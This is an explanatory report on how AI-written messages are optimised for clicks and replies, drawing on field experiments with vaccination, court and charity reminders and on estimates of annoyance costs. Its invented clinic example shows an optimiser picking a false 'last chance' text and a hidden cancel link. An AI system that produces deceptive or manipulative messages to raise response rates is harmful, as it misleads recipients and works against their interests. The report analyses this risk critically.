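# When optimizing AI-generated messages for response rates becomes manipulation

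## How messages are optimised for responses

Message optimisation means adjusting what an organisation sends, when, and to whom, so that more people respond. Clinics do it with appointment reminders, charities with appeals, shops with offers, and apps with notifications. The practice is much older than AI, but language models now write many of the messages and other software selects the most effective ones, in volumes too large for staff to read. The ethical worry is that selecting for responses may favour manipulation, defined provisionally here as influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgement.

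In this report, the *sender* is the organisation that has the messages written and sent, and chooses what the system should maximise. The *recipient* is the person who gets them. An *optimiser* is any procedure that changes messages to raise a measured score.

American firms use AI more in sales and marketing than in any other function. Using a US Census Bureau survey, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that about 18% of firms used AI, and that 52% of those used it in sales and marketing. Writing or editing was the most common task for which workers used generative AI, at 85%. Only about one in ten of the businesses approached replied, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. Political campaigns also use AI to write messages. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), a growing number of campaigns in the November midterms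 used language-model agents to text voters. These agents can hold thousands of conversations in a day, and some of them try to change the voter's mind.

### The response rate

Most senders start with the *response rate*, the share of recipients who do what the sender counts as success, such as clicking, replying, paying or visiting. *HGenPush* (2026), which describes a notification system at the Chinese video app Kuaishou, lists the click-through rate (the share of notifications that people click) among its core measures, along with daily active users and time spent in the app.

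Senders like the response rate for practical reasons. A server logs each click automatically, so measurement costs almost nothing. Most clicks come soon after the message, so the sender can make changes the same day. Each recipient either clicked or did not, which makes two versions easy to compare. The sender would have to ask recipients or wait months to find out whether they were glad of the message, or better off for it.

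### From the A/B test to the trained model

The simplest way to optimise a message is the *A/B test*. The sender writes two or more versions, and a computer randomly assigns one to each recipient. After a set number of sends, the sender compares the response rates and uses the version with the highest rate for everyone else. Because assignment is random, the groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a large enough gap in response rates can be attributed to the message.

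In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) reanalysed 17,681 headline tests that the American publisher Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. In one test, three headlines for the same article on fracking were each shown about 2,700 times. "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" drew 15 clicks. A headline promising a way to help in under five minutes drew 19, and one that cast Yoko Ono as the only obstacle to the drilling drew 34. Chance could easily explain the gap between 15 and 19, but is unlikely to explain the gap between 15 and 34.

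The drawback is waste. While a test of three headlines runs, two readers in three see a version that will lose. A *bandit algorithm* (the name comes from the gambler who must choose between several slot machines, or one-armed bandits) reduces the waste by moving traffic towards the better versions during the experiment. One common rule gives each version a score of

r + √(2 ln t / n),

where r is the version's response rate so far, n is the number of times the system has sent it, and t is the number of sends of all versions together. The next message to go out is the one with the highest score. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. A version with few sends has a large bonus and so gets further trials; as n grows the bonus shrinks, and a version with a poor record gradually drops out of use. A *contextual* bandit does the same with information about the recipient and the moment, so that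 different people can end up with different winners.

A bandit still begins with no information, so at first it sends good and bad versions alike. Past results can provide some information at the start. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on Upworthy's tests and used it to predict which headline would win. It was right 46.86% of the time, in tests that averaged a little over four headlines. They then fed its predictions into a bandit as if they were earlier sends, so a predicted click rate of 1% might count as 1,000 imaginary sends with 10 clicks. In simulations on the Upworthy data, this method collected 8–9% more clicks than A/B testing when traffic was scarce, and 4–5% more when it was plentiful. The language models in that experiment date from 2024, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what current models can do.

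These procedures give a sender different kinds of control. An A/B test can compare anything the sender can vary, including wording, timing, frequency and audience, but it compares only a few versions fixed in advance and normally ends with one winner for everyone. A contextual bandit also works from a fixed set of options, but it can choose again for each person and occasion, so one customer might get a text in the evening and another an email at breakfast. A language model can add new wording to the options, but it doesn't change timing, frequency or audience unless the sender connects it to other software.

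### How senders use these tools now

*LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (Agrawal, 2026), a survey of 28 academic and industry sources, separates four decisions behind every notification: whom to notify, what to recommend, when to send it and how to phrase it. Agrawal argues that phrasing has had the least attention and that most working systems still insert a name or a product into a template. Companies often credit "AI messages" with gains that came from better timing or targeting. In one trial that Agrawal describes, however, the delivery company DoorDash kept the recommended item the same and changed only the wording. Engagement rose by 1.8% over templates that were already personalised.

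Kuaishou has automated the wording of its notifications. Its staff can write a few thousand a day, while people upload hundreds of millions of videos or more. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model turns a video into a text description, and a language model then writes several candidate notifications in set styles such as suspense, emotion or practical use. A third model, called a reward model, is trained on pairs of messages from small A/B tests to predict which candidate will get more clicks. On past pairs, it picked the winner about 74% of the time. The system serves hundreds of millions of users a day.

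Timing and frequency have their own optimisers. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System*, report on software at Douyin, ByteDance's video app with over a billion users, that settles whether to send a notification and when to consider the next one. Its score adds up, over the day,

r⁺ − λ r⁻,

where r⁺ stands for the user becoming active in the app, r⁻ for the user switching notifications off, and λ for the weight that the company puts on the switch-offs. Staff can change λ without retraining the system. In live A/B tests the software raised the number of days on which people used the app by 0.28% and cut the rate of switch-offs by 1.9%. So a score can include some of the recipient's displeasure, at a price the sender sets.

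Email involves smaller volumes, and people make more of the decisions. Salvador (2026), in *AI marketing needs customer evidence and human judgement, researchers say*, reports on a method that a team including Wreetabrata Kar and James Reeder built from 34 of a company's past campaigns. A language model converts each email into numbers that represent its meaning, so two free-shipping offers get similar numbers even if they share few words. The method predicts how a new email will do from the results of similar past emails. It flags any email too unlike the past ones for a prediction, and marketers can then try that email in an A/B test. One flagged email, a birthday greeting, had the strongest effect on customer spending. When the researchers asked an AI model to choose its own five best emails, it picked ones that the method expected to do badly. This suggests that general fluency is a poor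 substitute for a record of what a company's own customers did, which helps explain why senders collect one.

### Clicks as a proxy

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Clicks are a proxy for what the sender wants, usually sales or regular use, and a looser proxy for what the recipient gets out of the message.

Companies know that clicks can rise without a matching rise in sales. The Japanese marketplace Mercari tested AI-written email titles on more than a million people who had recently stopped using its app. *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (Jobson, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) reports that taps on the items inside the emails rose by 24%, while the share of people who bought something did not measurably change. At Kuaishou, clicks rose by 14% on the messages that the new system replaced, while daily active users rose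 by 0.067%. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) reports a similar gap in a longer trial, which followed 8.8 million lapsed users of a delivery app for eleven months. In the first four months, days on which people opened the app from a notification rose by 65%, while days with a conversion, the company's measure closest to a purchase, rose by 0.3%. All three researchers work for Aampe, the company whose messaging system they tested, so they had good reason to look for a larger commercial effect.

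A sender loses money when clicks stop leading to sales, so it has a much stronger motive to notice that than to notice when sales stop benefiting the customer. None of these company trials measured whether customers benefited. At most, they counted signs of displeasure, such as unsubscribing or turning off notifications.

An optimiser can also work from measures other than clicks. In a 30-day study of messages encouraging physical activity, *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) had a bandit algorithm choose among four types of message and a language model word the chosen type for each participant. They judged the results by the participants' own daily ratings. The study had 54 active participants, far fewer than the commercial ones. The ratings took each person about five minutes a day, and that effort is a large part of why senders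 count clicks instead.

### Reminders, nudges and persuasion

Much of what senders optimise is harmless or useful. A *reminder* calls the recipient's attention back to a decision or task. *Persuasion* gives people reasons or appeals that they can weigh for themselves. A *nudge* is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or materially changing incentives. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*, which adds that a nudge must take little effort or money to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because it removes an option.

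A message can fit more than one of these three terms. A text that mentions tomorrow's dental appointment and asks how the patient will get there is both a reminder and a nudge. None of the terms refers to how many people respond.

### A clinic with five messages

In an invented example, a clinic has to fill its appointments. It texts each patient a week before their appointment and counts the text as a success if the patient taps "confirm" within two days. The clinic's language model has drafted five versions of the text. One hides the link for cancelling, while the other four make it as easy to see as the link for confirming.

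| Message | What the patient reads | Confirmations per 1,000 patients (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | "Your appointment is on Tuesday at 10:00. Confirm or cancel here." | 620 |
| Planning reminder | The same, plus "How will you get here, and when do you need to leave?" | 660 |
| Guilt appeal | "When you miss a visit, another patient goes without care. Don't let them down." | 690 |
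| Hidden-cancel reminder | The plain reminder with a large "confirm" button; the cancel link is in pale grey type two pages further on | 710 |
| False "last chance" | "This is your last chance to see a doctor this year. Confirm now." The clinic has free slots every week. | 740 |

False urgency does not always win in real life. The "last chance" headline about New York's water performed worst in its test. The figures here give false urgency the highest score so that choosing by score conflicts with being honest.

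Suppose the clinic runs an A/B test on 5,000 patients, 1,000 for each version. It gets 3,420 confirmations, finds that the false "last chance" message did best, and sends that to everyone from then on. A manager who cared only about the count might regret running the test, because the winning message would have brought in 3,700 confirmations from the same 5,000 people. A bandit algorithm would recover some of those 280 confirmations by moving patients to that message sooner. A model trained on the results would score new drafts highly if they resembled it. Each more advanced method gets the clinic to the same lie faster, and this can happen without anyone there deciding to lie.

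The count also leaves out things the clinic would want to know. A recovered patient who cancels frees the slot for someone else, which is good for both of them, but the cancellation scores the same as a text nobody read. Another patient rearranges a work shift because she believes there will be no other opening until January, and her tap scores the same as one from a patient who simply wanted to come. The guilt appeal is harder to classify, since its claims about missed visits may well be true.

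The response count ranks these five messages from 620 to 740 and cannot tell them apart morally. What can?

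## What reminders and nudges do in field experiments

How much a message matters morally depends partly on how much it can change what people do. The best evidence comes from *field experiments*, in which researchers randomly assign people to get a message or not in everyday life, then record what they do. Most find small effects. A text about a vaccine typically changes what one or two people in every hundred do. For a text about a court date, the range is from zero to about eight.

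Those are *percentage points*. If the share of people vaccinated goes from 5% to 6%, it has risen by one percentage point, or by 20%, and a headline writer can truthfully use either number.

### Vaccination texts

In a *megastudy*, researchers test many messages at once on the same population and compare the results with those of a *control group* that gets none of them. Katherine Milkman, a behavioural scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has led several on vaccination. One covered 74,811 adults who had primary care appointments at two health systems in the north-eastern United States between September 2020 and March 2021. Some got one of 19 versions of a message about the flu vaccine, sent in one or two texts during the three days before the visit, while the control group got only the usual appointment reminder. According to *A Randomized Trial of Behavioral Nudges Delivered through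 Text Messages* (2022), the texts raised the vaccination rate by 1.8 percentage points on average. The most effective version, which described the vaccine as "reserved for you", raised it by 3.1 points.

Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues (2022), in *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies*, tested 22 texts on Walmart pharmacy customers. According to *A guide to megastudies*, 28 teams of scientists designed the texts. The Communication Initiative's summary of the study lists some of their ideas, including a joke about spreading the flu and a claim that more Americans than ever were getting the shot. The most effective message was plainer, telling people that they could get a flu shot at Walmart and, three days later, that one was "waiting for you".

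Two later trials tested texts about COVID-19 boosters on people who had already seen many vaccine messages. Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*, sent 14 different texts to patients of UCLA Health, a Californian health system. Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, tested eight texts with the pharmacy chain CVS.

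| Setting | People | Vaccinated without the texts | Average gain (points) | Gain from the best text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two health systems, flu | 74,811 | about 30% | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Walmart, flu | 689,693 | 29.4% | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| UCLA Health, COVID-19 booster | 314,824 | 12.4% | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| CVS, COVID-19 booster | 3,662,548 | 5.1% | 1.05 | 1.2 |

All four trials measured behaviour by counting vaccinations in medical or pharmacy records. At CVS, the average gain was about 33,000 extra boosters within 30 days, or one for every 95 people who got the texts. The gain was still 0.9 percentage points after 90 days, so most of those people would not have come in a little later without the texts.

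Text messages don't always work. *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* reports a trial in which reminders made no substantial difference to vaccination rates and three nudges had no detectable effect.

### "Reserved for you"

The most effective texts in the first two trials told people that a shot was already theirs. Researchers suggest that people may value something more once it seems to belong to them. They may also take the wording as a recommendation, or as a sign that getting the shot will be quick.

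Part of the apparent advantage is luck. Whoever picks the best of 19 noisy results tends to pick one that chance has flattered, a problem known as the *winner's curse*. Statisticians correct for it by pulling each estimate towards the average of them all:

corrected effect = average + w × (measured effect − average),

where w lies between 0 and 1, and is smaller when the measurements are noisier. Among the first 47,306 patients at the two health systems, the top text seemed to add 4.6 points. The correction cut that to 2.8, which proved a good forecast of the 3.1 in the full sample. At Walmart, with about 30,000 people per text, the same correction only took the winner from 2.9 to 2.7. Any sender that runs an A/B test and keeps the top scorer faces the same problem, and the more versions it tries on small groups, the worse the problem gets.

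*Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders* (Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues, 2022) reports the cleanest test of the phrase itself, a smaller trial inside the first megastudy. It compared two nearly identical texts sent the evening before an appointment. One told patients that a flu shot "has been reserved for you", and the other that flu shots "will be available". In the "reserved" group 34.6% got vaccinated, against 33.2% in the "available" group and 31.3% of those who got neither text. Taken at face value, getting a text at all raised the vaccination rate by 1.9 percentage points, and the "reserved" wording added another 1.4. But with about 3,400 people in each group, the true effect of the wording could be anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of almost four.

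The texts also asked for a reply, and the "reserved" group was clearly more likely to text back yes (31.5%, against 26.5% of the other group). A sender optimising for replies would have chosen the "reserved" message, with much weaker evidence that it got anyone vaccinated. Buttenheim and colleagues think the phrase worked by getting more people to say yes. That may be right, but people who already meant to get the shot were presumably also the most likely to reply.

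The article describes no procedure for setting aside individual doses. For many patients, "reserved for you" may have meant only that the vaccine was in stock.

### How much is the reminder and how much the wording

The CVS trial is large enough to detect small differences between good texts. After correction for chance, the weakest text still had about 80% of the effect of the strongest. The best one suggested a day, time and branch for the appointment, based on the patient's last visit, and beat the plain version by 0.2 points. But all eight texts contained the words "waiting for you", so the trial can't measure that phrase's effect.

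At UCLA Health, texts that invited people to "claim your dose" did about 0.8 points better than texts without the phrase. That would be a large share of the best text's 1.9-point gain, but the researchers had not planned this comparison as a formal test, and the texts also differed in other ways. Adding the phrase and a booking link to a text that already carried a doctor's recommendation led to no clear improvement.

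Most of the gain, then, probably comes from being reminded at all, and good wording adds between 0.2 and 1 percentage point. That makes almost no difference to a single patient, but it is worth having for a sender with a long list, because better wording costs no more to send. An increase of 0.2 points means 2,000 extra boosters for every million people texted.

Senders also cannot easily work out which wording is better just by thinking about it. When 163 behavioural scientists with PhDs tried to predict the results of the CVS experiment, they expected the reminders to be about three times as effective as they were. Their ranking of the texts was only weakly related to the real one (a correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be perfect), and members of the public did no better than chance. Both groups expected an offer of free rides to the pharmacy to work best, but it added nothing to the effect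 of the plain reminder. These results are a fair reason to test messages on real recipients, which is also why senders turn to optimisers.

### Court dates

A missed court date can lead to a *bench warrant*, a judge's order to arrest the person at their next contact with the police. Many people miss the date because they forget it or misunderstand the paperwork. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020), Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah tested text reminders in New York City among people with summonses for minor offences. Without a text, 37.9% failed to appear. The texts cut that by about a fifth, or eight percentage points. The advocacy group Texas Appleseed (2026) reports that, in this study, texts with the date, time and place cut missed appearances by 23.5%, and texts that spelled out the consequences of missing court cut them by 26%. Again, the difference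 between the two wordings is much smaller than the effect of either.

*Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) lists two other trials whose results could be due to chance. Missed court dates fell by two percentage points in one trial of 10,228 defendants, and warrants rose by 1.8 points in another of 946. The two trials with clear effects covered only minor cases.

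To test reminders in more serious cases too, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues randomly assigned 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, to get texts or not. The texts went out seven days, three days and one day before each hearing, in English, Spanish or Vietnamese. At the first hearing, judges issued warrants for 12.1% of clients without reminders and 9.7% of those with them. The share jailed over a missed court date was 6.2% without reminders and 4.8% with them. (Harvard Kennedy School's *How text messages can help keep people out of jail* gives 6.6% and 5.2%, the same gap.) The programme cost about 60 cents per defendant per case.

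These texts, like the invented clinic's, asked people to confirm. About half did, and 2.9% of them then got a warrant, compared with 16.8% of those who had not confirmed. The researchers did not conclude that confirming prevents warrants, because reliable people may simply be more likely to confirm. If so, a system optimized for confirmations could get more of them without increasing court attendance.

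### Why published nudges look stronger

In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos collected every trial run by two large American *nudge units*, teams that test nudges for government agencies. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in a set of trials from academic journals.

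They attribute about 70% of that gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Suppose, for example, that 20% of people act without a nudge and the nudge truly adds 1.4 points. With 500 people in each group, a measured effect has to reach about five points to be statistically significant. If journals accept only significant results, every positive effect they publish for this nudge will be at least three times the true effect, even if every researcher is honest. With 10,000 people in each group, the threshold falls to about 1.1 points, so an accurate result can be published.

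In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.43, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied with *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). Correcting for missing studies reduced their estimate of the average to 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. They added that effects varied a lot, so some nudges might work even if the average one did not. Barnabas Szaszi and colleagues focused on this variation in a letter titled *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022). In their response, Mertens and colleagues also stressed the variation and called for research into when and for whom nudges work.

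The critics' "no evidence" conclusion and the vaccination trials imply effects of similar size. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who say yes. At Walmart p was 0.294, which gives 0.456. An effect of d = 0.43 would then be a gain of almost 20 percentage points, far more than any megastudy has found. An effect of d = 0.04 would be 1.8 points, and the Walmart texts averaged 2.0. So the critics were probably right about the size of a typical nudge, but an effect that small can still be real, though detecting it takes a very large trial. The megastudies are also less exposed to selective publication, since the researchers registered their plans in advance and reported every text they tried.

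### Following through and changing one's mind

A message can raise vaccination rates by helping people do what they already meant to do. It can remind them, prompt them to make a plan or make the task simpler. A message can also raise rates by changing what people want, either by adding pressure or by making the alternative look worse. In Quartz's *Text messages can nudge people to get Covid vaccines*, Milkman described the targets of the Walmart texts as people "who are not super highly motivated". She did not claim that the texts would persuade people who opposed the vaccine.

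In the booster trials, messages that helped people follow through have the better record. At CVS, the text with a suggested appointment performed best. At UCLA Health, a link to one pharmacy chain did half a percentage point better than a link to a long list of places, perhaps because people had one fewer decision to make. That difference was barely statistically significant.

Attempts to change people's minds did worse. Saccardo and colleagues wrote texts that explained how the new booster differed from earlier ones, who could get it and how severe COVID-19 could be. The 1,774 people who saw these texts online rated them as more persuasive than a plain text and said they were more likely to get the booster, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Among patients, the same texts did no better than the plain one. A sender that tested its messages only by asking people about their intentions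 would have wrongly expected these texts to work better.

Social pressure can raise turnout much more than an appeal to civic duty. In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer describe an experiment with letters sent to households before a 2006 primary election in Michigan. A letter about civic duty raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points. A letter that listed which neighbours had voted in the past, and promised an updated list after the election, raised it by 8.1 points. It is doubtful that the second letter counts as a nudge, since being exposed to the neighbours as a non-voter is a kind of penalty. A system optimising for turnout would still choose that letter because it had the larger effect.

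*Loss framing*, which stresses what people could lose, is harder to classify. The New York texts about warrants used it, but they were also true, and useful to anyone who didn't know that missing court could lead to arrest. The same text may remind one person and frighten another into going, and each counts as one appearance. To tell these effects apart, researchers would need to know what each person had intended beforehand, and none of the large trials' records showed this.

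### Messages written by language models

Experts wrote the texts in all these trials. Field trials of nudges written by language models are still few and small, and many do not measure behaviour.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment so far, reported in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*. They recruited 233 students living in dormitories at Tsinghua University in Beijing and recorded their electricity and hot water use for four weeks. For the next five weeks, a chatbot sent each student a weekly report. One group had to open a link and enter a code to read the report as text, and a second group got the same report as an image in the chat. A third group got the image plus advice from a language model, based on the student's profile, recent usage and earlier replies. The advice included specific actions, an everyday situation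 in which to try them, and an estimate of the savings in familiar terms. A researcher checked every suggestion for safety before it was sent.

Students who received the personalised advice used 2.03 kilowatt-hours of electricity per room per day, compared with 2.53 in the image group. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in forty. Hot water use differed by one litre per person per day, which is well within the range of chance. The students copied the readings from the university's own metering and billing system, so the figures measure behaviour, but only 169 of the 233 students supplied enough data for the electricity analysis.

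Students who received the advice also responded more. Of these students, 69.7% opened at least one report and sent at least one reply, compared with 58.2% in the image group, and 44.7% sent several replies within two days of a message, compared with 38.0%. These figures are the same whichever resource the students were supposed to save, but electricity use clearly fell, while the effect on hot water remained uncertain.

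Every group got feedback, so the trial can't show what the reports achieved compared with no feedback. The image group got no advice of any kind, so the trial also can't show that a language model's advice beats a printed list of tips from the housing office. Li and colleagues suggest that the advice helped because it spared students the work of turning a number into a plan. If so, it helped people follow through, as the suggested appointment at CVS did.

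Other trials have not shown a change in behaviour. In the small exercise study by Song and colleagues, participants rated messages higher when a language model had tailored them to the participant. They rated messages about the harms of inactivity lower than messages about the benefits of exercise. Changes in their motivation over the month were small and noisy. Li and colleagues also cite a 2026 trial by Neil Sehgal and colleagues, in which parents talked to a chatbot about vaccinating their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. The parents' intentions to vaccinate rose, but the increase had disappeared by day 45, and they did not report more vaccinations.

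Set side by side, responses and behaviour often disagree:

| Comparison | Response, rating or intention | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| "Reserved" against "available" flu text | 5 points more yes-replies | 1.4 points more vaccinations, possibly chance |
| Informative against plain booster text | Stated intention higher by about 0.4 out of 7, in a separate online sample | No detectable difference |
| Personalised advice against image report, electricity | 11.5 points more students opened and replied | 0.49 kilowatt-hours less per room per day |
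| Personalised advice against image report, hot water | The same 11.5 points | 1 litre less per person per day, possibly chance |
| Tailored against untailored exercise messages | Higher ratings | No result for exercise itself |

None of this tells against language models in particular, since the first two rows concern texts that people wrote.

### From behaviour to benefit

A message may change people's behaviour without leaving them better off. The strongest evidence that reminders can help the people who get them comes from the public defender's texts. Few people want to be jailed for forgetting a court date, and the trial measured jailing directly. Of the 2,898 clients assigned to get reminders, 107 opted out, more than half of them because the texts were reaching the wrong number.

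In other cases, it is less clear that changing people's behaviour benefits them. Emanuel and Ho ran a trial of court reminders with more than 30,000 defendants in 2018 and 2019. Missed hearings fell by 8.2 percentage points, from 21%, but jail bookings showed no clear change. They point out that a warrant may do little harm to a defendant who avoids the police. The court wanted defendants to appear, but whether appearing helped them had to be measured separately.

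The vaccine trials counted shots and relied on medical research to establish the benefit. That is reasonable for a patient who wanted the vaccine and kept putting it off, but less so for someone who had thought about it and decided against it. In Beijing, the advice saved each student about two dollars' worth of electricity and water over five weeks, while the language model cost about eight dollars per student to run. The savings don't account for any comfort students gave up, and running costs have since dropped. With charity appeals, the recipient pays, and a reminder that brings in more gifts can also make people leave the mailing list.

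For every extra booster at CVS, about 94 other people got the texts and either would have had the shot anyway or never had it. Counting vaccinations doesn't measure the burden of interrupting these people.

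## What a message costs the person who receives it

The *annoyance cost* of a message is the time and attention it takes from its recipient, and any guilt or irritation it causes, whether or not they respond. A text may take only a few seconds and cause only a twinge of guilt, but it can do this to everyone on the list, and usually only the few people whose behaviour changes can benefit.

Suppose that a message costs each recipient c, that a share p of recipients do something because of it, and that doing it is worth b to each of them. The average recipient then gains

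p × b − c,

so the message leaves people better off on average only if p × b is greater than c. Take a text that gets one person in a hundred to act and costs everyone ten cents' worth of attention. Among 1,000 recipients, the attention comes to $100 and ten people act, so each of the ten has to gain more than $10. A health check may well be worth that, but 10% off a pair of socks isn't.

The response rate is a poor guide to this sum. It counts people who would have acted anyway, so it is usually higher than p, and it contains no information about b or c.

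The same calculation applies to a change of wording. In the hypothetical clinic, the guilt appeal got 70 more confirmations per 1,000 patients than the plain reminder. If the guilt makes each patient 50 cents worse off, the total loss is $500, so the extra confirmations must be worth an average of more than about $7 each to the patients who made them for patients to benefit overall.

### A Danish charity's reminder

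To use the formula, someone has to measure c. *The hidden costs of nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2016) measured it by tracking who unsubscribed from a charity's mailing list. In May 2013 the Danish charity DanChurchAid emailed 17,391 past donors to ask for money for poor children in Africa. An anonymous donor had promised an extra 10 kroner (about $1.80) for each person who gave within ten days. A week later, a randomly chosen half got a reminder with no new information, unless they had already given or unsubscribed.

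| | One email | Email and reminder |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8,692 | 8,699 |
| Gave | 30 (0.35%) | 46 (0.53%) |
| Unsubscribed | 186 (2.1%) | 318 (3.7%) |

In *The Hidden Costs of Reminders*, published in Behavioral Scientist, Gravert reports that a reminder increased donations by 66% and unsubscriptions by 76%. The counts imply smaller increases, about 53% and 71%. Chance would produce a gap in donations this large about one time in fifteen, but it could hardly explain the gap in unsubscriptions. The reminder brought in 16 more donors and led 132 more subscribers to leave, about eight for every extra donor, yet a charity that tracked only donations would have considered it a success.

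People might unsubscribe because they have lost interest in the charity rather than because its emails annoy them. Damgaard and Gravert tested this in July 2015 with an email to about 43,500 past donors. A postscript told everyone that the charity normally wrote once a month. It also told a third of them that they would get only one email in the next three months, and another third that a partner would give a child a healthy meal for every subscriber who donated in response to the next email. Neither promise should have kept people subscribed if they no longer cared about the charity.

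With no promise, 71 people unsubscribed. The promise of fewer emails cut that to 44. The promise of a meal cut it to 52, but that difference was weak and disappeared once the researchers controlled for factors such as age and past giving. Donations hardly differed, with 94, 97 and 94 people giving. So at least some people unsubscribed because of the emails they expected to get. The charity considered a monthly email very infrequent, but most of its donors gave only once or twice a year.

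The promises seem mainly to have made people leave later. After the next email, a month later, 70 people left the group that had received no promise, 90 left the group promised fewer emails, and 97 left the group promised a meal. Over both emails, the totals were 141, 134 and 149, in the same order.

Among people who got a single ordinary email, the unsubscription rate was 2.1% in 2013 and 0.5% in 2015. For many of them, the 2013 email was one of the first from the charity, and by 2015 the people who disliked such emails had probably unsubscribed. A sender's unsubscription rate can therefore fall even if its emails are as annoying as before.

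### Putting a price on annoyance

Damgaard and Gravert put a monetary value on unsubscriptions by modeling a donor who makes decisions every month. The model assumes that her attention is limited, so without a message she remembers the charity only some of the time (never, in the version they estimated). A message always makes her remember.

Once she remembers, she decides whether to give. Giving brings a *warm glow*, the satisfaction of having given, and costs her the money. In the estimated version, a gift of g kroner is worth

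a × ln(1 + g) − g,

where a stands for how generous she feels that month. The best gift is a − 1 kroner if a is above 1, and nothing otherwise. Her generosity varies from month to month, and in most months it is far too low for her to give.

Each message also annoys her by a fixed amount, whether or not she gives. Unsubscribing permanently spares her only future messages, since she has already read this one. It also means she will forget to give in some later month when she would have been glad to. The value of those future opportunities to give is the *option value* of staying subscribed. She unsubscribes when she expects future annoyance to outweigh it.

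One reminder can raise both donations and unsubscriptions because donors' generosity varies from month to month. Those who feel generous when it arrives may give, while those who feel so ungenerous that they expect little from the next few emails either may unsubscribe.

Damgaard and Gravert used four and a half years of giving records to estimate how generosity varies. They then calculated how high the annoyance cost of each email would have to be for 0.5% of the donors in their model to unsubscribe, the same share as in the real data. Assuming that donors plan a year ahead, the cost was 12.95 kroner ($2.35) per email, or about three minutes' pay at the average Danish wage.

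In the 2016 working paper, 1.53% of donors give in a given month, and each of them comes out 723 kroner ahead after annoyance. Everyone else loses 12.95 kroner. The average is

0.0153 × 723 − 0.9847 × 12.95 ≈ −1.7 kroner,

so the email makes the average donor slightly worse off. The charity raises 1.38 kroner per person but loses 0.38 in future gifts from people who unsubscribe, which leaves it with one krone, or $0.18. That assumes it discounts future money at 10% a year. At 2%, future losses count for more and the gain falls to a quarter of a krone. All these figures are for an ordinary monthly email like the one in 2015, not for the follow-up reminder in 2013.

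The journal version, *The hidden costs of nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2018), instead reports that ignoring the hidden costs overstates the effect on donors' welfare by a factor of ten. The natural reading is that annoyance cancels about nine-tenths of the benefit, leaving donors slightly better off. Another version of the working paper, *The hidden costs of nudging* (Gravert and Damgaard, 2016), also reports the factor of ten and adds that the charity may lose, depending on how it values future gifts.

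The later result fits the model better. The model assumes that leaving takes no effort, so a donor who expected to lose from future emails would leave, yet 99.5% stayed. The negative average would also have turned positive if 1.8% of donors had given instead of 1.53%. The large benefit to givers comes mostly from an assumed formula, under which a person who gives 100 kroner ends up about 366 kroner better off before annoyance is subtracted. Nobody measured donors' actual satisfaction. The $2.35 and $0.18 are best treated as rough early estimates. In all the versions, annoyance cancels most or all of what donors gain.

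How much each responder must gain depends heavily on c. The table shows the break-even values for three sets of messages, first with c at ten cents per recipient and then with c at the Danish estimate.

| Messages | Share who changed behaviour | Gain each must get if c is $0.10 | Gain each must get if c is $2.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish follow-up reminder | 0.18% | about $55 | about $1,300 |
| CVS booster texts | 1.05% | about $10 | about $220 |
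| Santa Clara court texts, counting people kept out of jail | 1.4% | about $7 | about $170 |

Most people would pay far more than $170 to stay out of jail, so the court texts pass easily. The booster texts pass if they cost ten cents, but at $2.35 they pass only for people who value the protection highly. The Danish reminder fails at $2.35 even with the model's generous estimate of about $134 in benefit to givers before annoyance. The Danish cost is probably too high for the court and booster texts, since a request for money is likely to cause more guilt than a reminder of one's own court date.

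### Paying for a message, or paying to avoid it

Another way to measure a message's value is to ask recipients what they would pay to receive or avoid it. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, did this for home energy reports. These letters compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. Central Hudson, a utility in New York State, sent up to four reports over one winter to about half of 19,929 households.

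The working paper *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2016) describes in detail the survey these households got at the end of the winter. The survey offered a series of choices between a cheque alone and a cheque with four more reports. A person who chose the reports and $9 over $10 alone valued the reports at $1 or more, while a person who chose $9 alone over the reports and $10 was giving up $1 to avoid them. The utility carried out one of each person's choices, picked by lottery, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

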